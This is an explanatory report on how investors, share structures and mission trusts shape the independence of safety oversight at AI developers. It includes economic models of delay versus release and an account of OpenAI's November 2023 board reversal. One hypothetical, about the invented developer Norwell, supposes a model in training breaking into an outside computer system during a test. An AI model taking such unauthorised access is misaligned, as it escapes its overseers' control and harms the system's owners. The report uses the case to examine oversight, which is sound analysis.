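# How Investors and Ownership Affect the Independence of Safety Oversight at AI Developers

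## Who owns AI developers and what independent safety oversight means

A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models. Training them is so expensive that the younger companies sell large ownership stakes to pay for it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, raised $122 billion in March 2026 and another $15 billion in November, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Its rival Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026, the largest initial public offering on record according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026).

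Both companies also say that AI could do catastrophic harm, and both have promised that certain people inside or above the company, who may sit on a board, a committee or a trust, can put safety before profit. Whether those people can do so depends partly on who owns the company, because owners may be able to replace them, pay them, or withhold money from the company until they give way.

### Shares, votes and boards

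A share can carry economic rights and voting rights. Economic rights are a claim on profits and on the proceeds of a sale. Voting rights are the power to elect directors and decide other matters, such as a merger. An ordinary share carries both, so someone who owns 30% of the company casts 30% of the votes. But a company's charter (its founding legal document) can separate the two, so a percentage stake shows how much power an investor has only if it measures votes. Alongside its listing, Anthropic sold $26 billion of stock to seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, and Observer notes that these shares generally carry no vote. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a class of stock with no economic rights.

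Shareholders normally elect a company's board of directors, which appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the biggest decisions, while the executives run the company from day to day. In startups, investors usually want more direct control. According to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), venture capital firms, which buy into young and risky companies, typically insist on board seats and take preferred shares, a class with privileges that ordinary shares lack. The paper cites one court case in which a single firm ended up with more than 65% of a startup's stock, and another in which an investor reached 60% while the founder was left with 3%. If the company later runs short of cash, new investors may demand a new board in return for funding, which gives anyone whose job is to slow the company down reason to worry.

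Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act for the benefit of a defined party or purpose. In an ordinary company, that means the company and its shareholders, and in a nonprofit, it means the charitable purpose. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of those affected by the company. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (The Korea Times, *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records*, 2026).

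A public benefit corporation differs less from an ordinary company than its name suggests. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit, but they have wide room to favour either. Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue over that balance, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less. Members of the public have no claim of their own. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, argues that directors of an ordinary Delaware company can already put safety first if they can plausibly defend the choice as good for shareholders in the long run, and that courts rarely second-guess them. If Weiss is right, the public benefit form adds little to the freedom directors already had.

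A mission controller is a stronger device. It is a foundation or trust, not chosen by investors, that appoints directors to protect a company's stated mission. OpenAI has a foundation in this role and Anthropic has a trust. A mission controller may still have money at stake. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, has more to spend when OpenAI does well. Its interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

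### The owners of the main developers

Ownership stakes in OpenAI change with every funding round. Microsoft held about 27% after a reorganisation in October 2025, 25% in June 2026 and 24% in September, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, has been increasing its stake. In February 2026, SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) forecast that it would hold about 13% once it had paid in full, and TNOnline's *SoftBank investe mais US$ 10 bilhões na OpenAI* reported the final payment on 1 October. The OpenAI foundation's stake was set at 26% in October 2025, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. If new shares have since diluted the foundation at the same rate as Microsoft, it now holds closer to 23%, before counting its rights to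 further shares.

| Developer | Largest owners | Who elects the board | Listed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, 26% (October 2025); Microsoft, 24% (September 2026); SoftBank, about 13% (October 2026) | The OpenAI Foundation (since October 2025) | No (November 2026); listing expected in 2027 |
| Anthropic | Amazon, 14.7%; Google, 13.7% (November 2026) | Anthropic's trust elects four of the seven directors (November 2026) | Yes, since 19 November 2026 |
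| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, Google's parent, owns all of it | Alphabet's shareholders; founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have a majority of votes (2025) | Through Alphabet |
| Meta | Founder Mark Zuckerberg; index fund managers (2025) | Shareholders; Zuckerberg has a majority of votes (2025) | Yes |
| xAI, within SpaceX since February 2026 | Founder Elon Musk (June 2026) | SpaceX's shareholders; Musk has a majority of votes (June 2026) | Through SpaceX, since June 2026 |
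| Microsoft | Index fund managers, chiefly Vanguard and BlackRock (2025) | Shareholders, with one vote per share (2025) | Yes |

These owners have different interests. A commercial investor buys shares mainly for financial return. A strategic investor also does business with the developer, usually by selling it chips or computing power, and that business can matter more to the investor than the shares. Microsoft received $10 billion in revenue from its agreements with OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, almost 11% of its total sales, according to Infobae. Vanguard and BlackRock are universal owners, investors with holdings across nearly the whole economy, so an AI accident might also damage their other investments.

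Microsoft is the only company in the table whose outside shareholders could replace the entire board by an ordinary vote. At the other five, a founder, a group of founders or a mission controller can prevent this. Anthropic counts as a controlled company, meaning that a single holder has most of the votes for directors, so it is allowed to skip some stock exchange rules on board independence. If commercial investors weaken safety oversight at these five companies, they must therefore do so mostly by means other than electing directors.

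### Six questions that test independence

Independent safety oversight means that some people can learn of a safety problem and stop or change a decision, and that those who profit from the decision cannot easily remove or reward them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control similarly, as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt it while that can still change the outcome. Those people must also answer for failing to use that capacity. Under this definition, an adviser who can only warn has no control. An off switch is also of little use if nobody has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to press it.

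"Independent" is an easy word for a company to apply to its own committee. Six questions, which an outsider can check against charters, contracts and conduct, make it harder to apply loosely:

1. Who appoints the overseers?
2. Who can remove them, and with how many votes?
3. Who pays them, and does their pay rise with the value of the company?
4. What are they told, and can they find things out without asking the executives?
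5. What can they stop?
6. Whom does the law say they serve?

Norwell, an invented developer, is a public benefit corporation with a safety committee of five directors. A charitable trust appoints all five, but Norwell's charter lets shareholders dismiss any of them by a two-thirds supermajority, and three investors together hold 70% of the votes. Each member receives a flat fee plus share options that would be worth several million dollars if Norwell went public. The committee sees only the test results that executives send it. It can block a model's public release but has no say over training or internal use. Its members owe the balancing duty of a public benefit corporation, so the law neither requires them to put safety first nor prevents them from doing so.

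Suppose that a model still in training breaks into an outside computer system during a test, a month before Norwell needs to raise money. If the executives class the event as minor, the committee is not told. If a worried engineer tells the committee anyway, it has no power to halt the training. It could announce that it will refuse the eventual release, but the three investors have the votes to dismiss it first, and every member knows that a cancelled listing would reduce the value of their options. Taking the options away would help a little, but the other weaknesses would remain. One bad answer among the six can be enough to make the others irrelevant.

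It also matters whether the answers hold in practice. Weiss points out that startups are controlled not only through board seats and vetoes but also informally, by whoever supplies their money, computing power or expertise. Norwell could rewrite its charter so that only the trust can dismiss the committee, and a chip supplier with no shares could still make a delay very costly. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want every answer to include a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or an admission that nobody has. They treat an untested power to stop as only a claim. This standard is demanding, but it would identify a committee that looks powerful only because nobody has challenged it. It is a proposal, not a finding that companies that meet it are safer.

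### Two claims about investors and a third possibility

People who favour broad ownership argue that more numerous and varied owners strengthen a developer's ethical principles and its industry's standards. With many owners, no single one can dictate decisions. A company that raises money from the public must publish its accounts, its main risks and the terms on which insiders hold power. Universal owners, which hold shares across the whole economy, have a financial reason to care about harm to the rest of it. Because the same funds own several developers, they can press all of them for the same standard, which makes each developer less afraid of being the only one to slow down. Giving employees or the public a say would extend this influence to people who bear the risks but own little of the company.

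Anthropic's listing gives some support to part of this. Its filings revealed about $900 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and they describe how its founders and its trust hold control. Both help in judging the pressure on that trust. But the law requires such disclosure to inform people deciding whether to buy shares, so it covers finances much more fully than safety tests. Wider ownership also does not necessarily spread power. Anthropic planned to offer up to 20% of the shares in its offering to individual investors, The Korea Times reports, but holders of those shares cannot outvote the founders or the trust, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) explains. Small shareholders also have little reason to monitor a company when most of any benefit would go to others.

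The opposing claim is that commercial shareholders weaken or remove independent oversight. They invested for growth, and a delay for safety costs them money immediately, while the harm it prevents might never have happened or might have fallen on strangers. Weiss argues that even overseers whose interests match society's exactly may yield to investors if the alternative is to let the company fail, since its failure would leave the field to rivals who may be less careful. People who think shareholders weaken oversight usually cite November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and pressure from investors and employees brought him back within five days. Rosenbacke and colleagues go further and claim that capital committed to fast growth will prevent developers from slowing down, though they assert this more than they demonstrate it. A reasonable reply is that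 investors also lose a great deal if an accident ruins the company, and that a developer funded by a government or a rich founder would face pressure too.

The two claims can both be true of the same company, because one is about the number and variety of its owners and the other is about what those owners want. A developer that brings in forty hedge funds, for example, makes its ownership both broader and more commercial. A stock market listing could easily improve disclosure while also raising the cost of a safety delay.

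Both claims also depend on the assumption that overseers do better the freer they are from investors, which may be wrong. Overseers who are free of investors may act badly because they answer to nobody. Trustees who choose their own successors, whom no one can dismiss, and who draw a fixed salary from an endowment would do very well on the questions about appointment, removal and pay, but they might still be idle, mistaken, or devoted to a chief executive they admire. Weiss separates conflict problems, where managers knowingly put something else ahead of safety, from competence problems, where they fail to see the danger. Removing the overseers' financial interest helps with conflict problems but not with competence problems, and outsiders usually know less about the technology than the people building it.

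Holding overseers accountable can make them too cautious. An overseer who is penalized only when something goes wrong can avoid penalties by refusing everything, just as a surgeon can keep his death rate low by turning away the sickest patients, an example from Rosenbacke and colleagues. They propose judging overseers on how they decided rather than on the outcome, by asking whether they had the evidence, admitted what they did not know and answered warnings in writing. If shareholders do the judging, the overseers again answer to the people they were meant to be independent of. The safeguard stops depending on who owns the company if a court or regulator judges them instead.

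## What different kinds of owner gain and lose from a safety delay

Shareholders who judge a company's safety overseers could push them towards caution or haste, depending on how much each shareholder would lose from a delay. A small model helps to work out which.

Suppose a developer has built an AI system that its safety staff are unsure about. It can release the system now or wait until they have dealt with the problem. Releasing now earns extra profit *G* but carries a probability *p* of causing harm *H* to people and businesses outside the company. The company bears a fraction *k* of that harm through lawsuits, fines and lost customers, and others bear the rest. Assume for now that waiting removes the risk entirely and that no rival releases something similar in the meantime.

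An owner with a share *s* of the company gains *sG* from immediate release. If the harm happens, the company's payments cost this owner *skH*. The owner also bears a fraction *d* of the damage that the company does not pay for, because some of it hits the owner's other investments. That costs a further *d*(1 − *k*)*H*. Since the harm happens only with probability *p*, the owner prefers delay when

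*sG* < *p* × [*skH* + *d*(1 − *k*)*H*]

Dividing both sides by *s* gives

*G* < *pH* × [*k* + (1 − *k*) × *d*/*s*]

The owner compares the extra profit with the expected harm, but counts in full only the harm that the company will pay for. The owner scales the rest by *d*/*s*, their exposure to the outside damage relative to their exposure to the company. The size of the stake does not matter by itself. If *d* is zero, an investor with 20% of the company and one with 0.2% want the same thing, because a bigger stake raises the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

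As an illustration, not an estimate, release without delay might earn the developer an extra $10 billion (*G*) but carry a 1% chance (*p*) of causing $2 trillion in harm (*H*), of which the developer would pay for 5% (*k*). The expected harm is $20 billion, twice the extra profit. A specialist investor that owns only AI shares bears almost none of the unpaid damage (its *d* is about zero), so it counts only 5% of the expected harm, or $1 billion, and prefers release. With a 2% stake, it would gain $200 million and expect to lose $20 million. An index fund, which buys a slice of every large listed company, might hold 8% of the developer (*s*) and bear 8% of the unpaid damage (*d*). Because these shares are equal, it counts the whole $20 billion and prefers delay, giving up $800 million to avoid an expected loss of $1.6 billion.

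The specialist's preference switches when *d*/*s* reaches about 47%. It would also switch if the company paid for more of the damage, but *k*, the share it pays, would have to rise from 5% to 50%. For the index fund, *k* makes no difference, because any damage the company doesn't pay for falls on the fund's other holdings.

The model leaves out any benefit to customers from having the product sooner. It also treats *p* as known, when people inside a developer often disagree about it. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% instead of 1% expects only $2 billion of harm and will favour release even if they care about every victim. So two owners with identical holdings can disagree about whether to delay.

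### Founders, employees, charities and suppliers

A founder usually has most of their wealth in the company, so their financial incentives are those of a specialist investor, however large their stake. Founders also have other motives. A disaster would ruin their reputation, and some started their companies because they feared one, but they may also badly want to build the technology before a rival does. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, describes this mixture of motives at OpenAI, whose founders began without a focus on profit and added for-profit elements after concluding that they could not compete without far more capital.

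Employees with shares are in a similar position, with less money to fall back on. An employee who receives only a salary gets little of *G* and could lose their job if an accident wrecks the company, so they have reason to prefer the safer choice. Owning shares can reverse that preference. In February 2024, OpenAI employees could sell shares at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier, and a delay that spoiled the sale would have cost some of them a great deal of money. *Amoral Drift* calls employees and suppliers with large stakes "superstakeholders", because they can also withdraw labour or computing power that the company cannot do without. The chapter suggests giving staff more shares if the company meets its safety goals, which would in effect charge them for part of *H*. But such awards typically run for three years, while some harms may take much longer to appear,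 and somebody has to measure safety in a way that staff cannot game.

A charity funded by the company's stock has the same financial interests as a specialist but, like a public body, exists to serve the public. In the example, a charity with a 26% stake, which is what the OpenAI Foundation held in October 2025, would gain about $2.3 billion for grants from release, net of its share of the expected payouts. Release would also expose the public to $19 billion of expected harm that nobody would compensate. If the trustees value a dollar of harm to the public as much as a dollar of benefit from their grants, they should want the delay. But if they believe that each dollar they give away does more than about eight dollars of good, they should want the release. Charities that fund cheap medicines might well believe that. So even trustees who are sincerely committed to the public may oppose a delay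 when their grants depend on the company's growth.

Strategic investors have gains that the basic model leaves out. Weiss lists early access to technology and staff, new markets for the investor's own products, and information about possible partners. Let *B* be the value of such benefits that a delay would destroy. The investor's gain from release is then *sG* + *B*, so it behaves as if the extra profit were *G* + *B*/*s*. For a supplier with 24% of the developer and $1 billion of its own profit at risk, the $10 billion becomes about $14 billion. The smaller the stake, the more *B* matters relative to *G*. For a chip supplier, though, *B* could be negative if the delay consists of more testing, because the supplier gets paid for training and testing whether or not the system is released. A large technology company may also bear some *d*, for instance if a developer's system helps criminals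 break into the company's products.

Limits on profit do not remove these side benefits. OpenAI used to cap its investors' returns at up to 100 times the money they put in. Weiss points out that an investor can still profit through commercial contracts with the developer, and that a cap can also make shareholders less patient. They have less reason to give up profit now for a delay if they would gain little from the company becoming much more valuable later.

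### Universal ownership and shareholder welfare

The argument that broad ownership improves safety depends on owners resembling the index fund in the example. Gosling (2024), in *Universal Owners and Climate Change*, traces the idea of universal ownership to a 1996 book by Monks and Minow and to later work by Hawley and Williams. Advocates have since applied it to many systemic risks, which Gosling notes include artificial intelligence as well as climate change and antimicrobial resistance.

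*Externalities and the Common Owner* (Condon, 2021) gives an example in which BlackRock forces the oil companies Exxon and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40%, and their share prices fall by 20% as a result. BlackRock's holdings in the two companies would lose $6.3 billion. Using a standard economic model of climate damage, Condon calculates that the rest of its portfolio would avoid $9.7 billion of harm, leaving BlackRock $3.4 billion better off. In the model of an AI safety delay, the $6.3 billion corresponds to what the owner gives up by delaying, and the $9.7 billion to the harm it would otherwise bear elsewhere. Condon uses the theory to explain why diversified investors have pressed oil companies on emissions, and observes that shareholders with concentrated holdings seem to support proposals on emissions less. Diversified investors protecting their other shares would produce this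 pattern, but differences in what clients want could also explain it.

The theory applies best to AI harms that would spread through many listed businesses, such as a cyberattack that shut down banks and shipping companies. It applies less well when most of the victims own no shares.

Shareholders might also care about strangers for their own sake. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) point out that the people who ultimately own companies give to charity and buy electric cars. If someone would spend $100 of their own to prevent $120 of pollution, they might want a company they own to do the same. The economist Milton Friedman thought that companies should make money and leave shareholders to do good with it. Hart and Zingales agree about charitable gifts, since a shareholder can give to charity as easily as a company can, but disagree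 where the profit and the harm come from the same act and nobody can cheaply reverse the harm afterwards. In their example, if Walmart sells high-capacity ammunition magazines and its shareholders spend the profits on gun control, this may achieve less than not selling the magazines. Releasing a dangerous AI system seems to be a similar case, because shareholders could not undo a catastrophe by donating their profits.

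In their model, each shareholder puts a weight between zero and one on harm to others and votes as if their vote would decide the outcome. In the delay model, this weight replaces *d*/*s*. A specialist investor with no other holdings would therefore vote for delay if they cared about a stranger's dollar at least 47% as much as their own, which is a high threshold.

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) reach a much more hopeful result in *Exit versus Voice*. If most shareholders are diversified and care even slightly about others, a vote gives the outcome that a benevolent planner would choose. For example, a saver who owns one hundred-millionth of the developer might lose $100 from a delay that is expected to leave society as a whole $10 billion better off. Even a saver who puts a weight of one in a million on the welfare of others values that benefit at $10,000 and votes for the delay.

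The two papers differ so much because of one assumption. In the 2017 paper, shareholders feel responsible for harm only in proportion to their stake, so a tiny stake reduces the harm they count as well as the profit they receive. In the 2022 paper, they count all of the harm. The 2022 result depends heavily on people voting that way, and real shareholders may fall anywhere between the two.

Broccardo and colleagues also compare voting with selling. When concerned investors sell a polluting company's shares, the price falls, which gives its managers some reason to clean up. But investors who don't care about the pollution buy the cheaper shares, which partly reverses the fall. Only people with strong concerns find selling worthwhile, and if nobody is willing to pay most of the cost of cleaning up, the only stable outcome in the model is that nobody sells. Selling does work better than voting,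 however, if most investors are purely selfish, because they vote for pollution. For a safety-minded shareholder in an AI developer, keeping the shares and voting is therefore usually the better choice, provided that the vote counts. The result assumes a binding vote on the company's policy, which outside shareholders could not win at most of the main developers.

### When a diversified owner would still choose release

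Gosling proposes two tests for any claim that universal owners will act on a problem. Solving it must plausibly improve returns on the whole portfolio, and investors must plausibly be able to bring about a solution. The index fund in the worked example easily passes the first test, but changing a single assumption can make it fail. The amounts below are totals for all shareholders, before multiplying by the fund's 8%.

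| Change to the example | Profit given up by delaying | Expected harm the fund counts | Fund prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (*d* = *s*) | $10bn | $20bn | Delay |
| Only 30% of the unpaid harm reaches investments like the fund's | $10bn | $6.7bn | Release |
| The harm comes 20 years later, discounted at 7% a year | $10bn | $5.2bn | Release |
| Rivals bring back 60% of the risk | $10bn | $8bn | Release |
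| Release also earns $12bn for other companies the fund owns | $22bn | $20bn | Release |

Index funds own large companies, so their losses in a disaster don't reflect all the harm to people. Kahan and Rock (2022), in *Systemic Stewardship with Tradeoffs*, point out that a universal owner has no financial reason to prevent damage to someone's health, or damage that businesses can pass on to customers through higher prices. Tallarita (2023), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, adds that index funds also have little exposure to small firms and poorer countries. He examined BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds, which together managed $1.4 trillion. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's people and 15% of its output, but provided only 8% of the revenues of the companies in those funds. An AI-assisted epidemic that killed mostly poor people could therefore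 have little effect on *d*, even if it were among the worst events in history.

Tallarita also argues that investors discount the future too steeply. Most experts would discount climate damage at 1% to 3% a year, while the stock market's rate is 7% or more. At 2%, harm 20 years away would still count for $13.5 billion in the example, enough for the fund to prefer delay. This objection is weaker for AI harms that might arrive within months of a release.

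Competition could matter more. Kahan and Rock show that Condon's calculation fails if other oil producers offset more than 35% of the benefit, and they cite an estimate that around half of a cut in American production would reappear elsewhere. Similarly, an AI developer's delay protects almost nobody if its closest rival releases an equally dangerous system in the meantime. There are far fewer frontier developers than oil producers (Kahan and Rock count about 9,000 independent ones in the United States alone), so replacement is less certain, but it could be quick. If customers move to a listed rival, an index fund has an advantage over a specialist because it owns part of that company too, so its true loss is less than $10 billion.

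Because the fund owns so many companies, it also has more to gain from fast AI growth. The worked example includes only the developer's profit, but a release may also benefit chipmakers, cloud providers and the businesses that use the product. Anthropic's commitments of about $900 billion are future sales for other companies, several of which are in every broad index. As AI-related companies become a larger part of the stock market, a general slowdown in AI costs an index fund more, even though its stake in each company remains 8%. Universal owners might therefore support a delay by one developer but oppose a pause by all of them.

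Limited liability affects owners unequally. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, and a company can't pay out more than it has, which limits *k*. A developer worth $50 billion could pay at most 2.5% of a $2 trillion harm. OpenAI, valued at $1.25 trillion in November 2026, could on paper pay far more, so for companies of that size the difficulty of proving who caused the damage may protect shareholders more than bankruptcy would. Harms of tens of trillions of dollars would exceed what even these companies could pay. Specialist investors can ignore any harm beyond what the company can pay, while a universal owner still bears much of it through other holdings.

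### From preferring delay to bringing it about

A fund may do little to get a delay even when its clients would gain from one. An index fund's manager does not own the shares and earns only a fee. On the original numbers, the delay leaves the fund's clients $800 million better off, and a manager charging 0.1% a year would collect about $800,000 a year in extra fees. Kahan and Rock agree that such incentives are weak, but they think the extra fees are still worth having for the largest funds, and give them a stronger incentive to act than any undiversified shareholder has. Rose (2024), in *A Hard Look at Portfolio-Focused Stewardship*, doubts that managers who tried to give up some of one company's value to raise the portfolio's would produce a net gain for diversified investors, given the practical obstacles.

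Fund managers also owe duties to clients whose interests conflict. The same firm may run one fund that holds the whole market and another that holds only technology shares, so a delay that helps savers in the first can cost savers in the second money. The developer's directors, meanwhile, have a legal duty to serve their own company, not its shareholders' other investments. That should be less of an obstacle at OpenAI and Anthropic, which are public benefit corporations, but the funds cannot outvote whoever controls them. At Microsoft, outside shareholders do have the votes, but directors have ordinary duties. Tallarita found a similar problem in energy. Of 253 oil, gas and coal companies in a broad global index, those with insiders owning more than 5% of the shares made up two-thirds of the group by weight.

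Kahan and Rock expect universal owners to limit themselves to requests they can plausibly present as good for the company itself. In AI, those might include publishing test results or reporting accidents promptly. Such measures could be useful, but they cost far less than a $10 billion delay. Gosling similarly finds that investors have very little power to change the outcome of climate change, though he thinks the extreme damage from runaway warming justifies modest goals. A catastrophic AI risk might also justify modest goals.

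A fund could respond to competition between developers by pressing all of them to wait together, but this creates a risk under antitrust law, which forbids rivals to restrict competition by agreement. Hart and Zingales warn that managers who serve diversified owners might exploit their joint monopoly power without making an agreement. Kahan and Rock cite a study suggesting that shared ownership of American airlines raised fares, although later research gave varying results. Andrus and Simpson, responding to Condon on behalf of the Californian pension fund CalPERS, say that the research they reviewed did not support the idea that common owners control prices. Kahan and Rock think that funds trying to reduce pollution have less to fear from antitrust law than funds trying to reduce competition. They concede that outsiders may struggle to tell the two apart, since an airline that flies less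 pollutes less and can charge more. A joint delay by AI developers would be just as ambiguous, because each could go on selling its existing products without having to compete with better ones.

### Dispersed owners and diversified owners

A company's ownership is dispersed when many people each hold a little of it, and an owner is diversified when they hold shares in many companies. Advocates of broad ownership often want both, but only diversification raises *d*/*s*. If ten million people each put their savings into a single AI developer, its ownership would be highly dispersed, but each of them would still have the specialist's reasons to favour release.

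Even if 100 million fully diversified savers owned the developer in equal parts, each would gain only $100 in expectation from the delay. Few would read a long technical filing for $100, especially since a single vote almost never decides the outcome. Broccardo and colleagues accept that small investors will not pay to put proposals to a vote. They suggest that funds could do so to attract concerned savers, which would return the votes to a large institution.

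Takeovers can also end a safety policy when ownership is dispersed. In the theory that Hart and Zingales call "amoral drift", a bidder offers a high price for a careful company, planning to make it more profitable by dropping its principles. Each small shareholder knows that their own decision to sell will hardly affect the result, so they feel no responsibility for it and take the money. Directors who see this coming may abandon the principles first to keep the share price up. A founder or trust with most of the votes can block such a bid, so concentrated control can protect a safety policy that dispersed owners would give up, though it also protects a founder who has no safety policy.

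Share ownership is less dispersed than it used to be. Institutions held little more than 5% of American shares in 1950 and now hold nearly 80%, according to a review of Condon's article in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. Any two competing companies now have a better than 90% chance of sharing an investor that owns at least 5% of each. A handful of diversified managers can monitor a developer and press it to wait more easily than millions of savers could. Condon also worries about this power, because it would leave a few fund managers regulating whole industries without answering to the public.

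## How investors and employees reversed the OpenAI board in 2023

In 2023, OpenAI's investors had no voting power over its board, yet within five days they and the company's staff got the board to reverse its decision to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive.

### A company designed to resist investors

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit that would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its directors chose their own successors, and donations funded it, including about $38 million from Musk. By 2017, the founders had concluded they needed a much bigger computer. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who became chief scientist, testified that Musk accepted the idea of a for-profit company but insisted on control and most of the economic interest, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9* (2026). The founders could not agree,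 and Musk left the board in early 2018.

The next year, the directors moved the business and its staff into a new for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion. Fried and Reiter (2026) describe the arrangement in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. By 2023, Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion and held 49% of the subsidiary. The nonprofit, employees and other investors held the rest. Investors' and employees' returns were capped, and any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's directors had full control of the subsidiary.

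OpenAI warned every investor in a notice that they might lose all their money and that it would be wise to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation". It added that its duty to its mission of building safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of humanity took precedence over any obligation to make a profit.

The board therefore did well on most of the six questions that test independence. It appointed and removed its own members, it could stop anything the company did, and it had a legal duty to serve the mission. Most directors apparently owned little or no stock in the company. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that OpenAI had been "structured to resist pressure from investors". But she added that the structure depended on executives keeping the board informed, and this was its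 weak point. The directors learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened.

### From dismissal to reinstatement

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and several people involved in the November 2023 events testified under oath at the trial in spring 2026. When those events began, the board had six members: Altman, the chief executive; Brockman, the chair; Sutskever; McCauley; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive.

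Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. When the independent directors (Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo) asked for evidence, he wrote them a 52-page memo. It accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing AGI safely. Most of the screenshots he used came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. She later testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* records that he sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

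On Friday 17 November, all four directors other than Altman and Brockman voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive and remove him from the board. They told him on a video call at noon and made Murati interim chief executive. Brockman resigned in protest. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. Microsoft, which had only a few minutes' notice, publicly reaffirmed its partnership with OpenAI and its support for Murati.

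Microsoft soon pressed the board privately to bring Altman back, and Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, led other investors in the same effort. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the directors' duty could not be to let it die. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission.

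On Sunday, the board refused to give way. It hired Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati, and told staff that dismissing Altman was the "only path to advance and defend the mission". Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, and it offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff. By the end of Monday, about 700 of the 770 employees, including Murati and Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned.

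On Wednesday 22 November, the board announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed, two new directors joined him, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk* reports that Musk's lawyer suggested to Altman at the trial that Altman had made his return conditional on removing the old board and on vetting new directors with the approval of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. If that is right, Microsoft helped to choose the people who would oversee its investment, even though it had no votes. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they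 replaced.

### Why the board could not use its power

The directors kept their full legal authority throughout, but they gave in because the staff could leave. Without its staff, OpenAI would have been worth very little to its investors and done very little for its mission.

A simple calculation shows why this can move directors who care only about the mission. Suppose that they value an intact OpenAI under a new chief executive at 1, an intact OpenAI under Altman at *v*, and the collapse of OpenAI at *c*. If they refuse to reinstate Altman, the staff leave with probability *q*. Refusing is the better choice when

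(1 − *q*) + *qc* > *v*

If *v* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.3, the directors should refuse unless they think the chance of a mass departure exceeds about 71%. If *c* is zero, the threshold falls to 50%. If *c* is at least as high as *v*, they should refuse however likely a mass departure is. Toner's remark about destroying the company implied that *c* could be high. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that at that point his answer was "definitely" no. He testified that he changed sides because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

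Microsoft's offer probably raised *q*, because employees could now leave together for an employer with plenty of money and computing power. It probably also lowered *c*. If OpenAI had collapsed, most of its researchers would have continued their work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit's directors had no authority, so letting OpenAI fail would not have made the research any safer.

The directors' own pay was not a factor in this calculation. Taking away overseers' shares, or letting them appoint their own successors, would not have protected them from such a threat. Researchers willing to stay under a new chief executive might have helped, or a supplier bound by contract to keep serving the company whoever ran it.

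### What investors and employees each contributed

Pressure from employees appears to have been decisive in the reversal. After two days of pressure from investors, including Microsoft and Thrive, the board hired Shear and stood by its decision. It gave in only after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave. Microsoft, however, had made that threat much easier to carry out.

Microsoft also had its own reasons to make the offer. Courthouse News reports that Nadella testified he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. He also feared a mass departure, which he said would be bad for both companies, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*. Hiring the staff would have protected Microsoft if OpenAI collapsed, and the offer pressured the board whether or not Nadella meant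 it to. Toner testified that Microsoft was a critical, if indirect, player.

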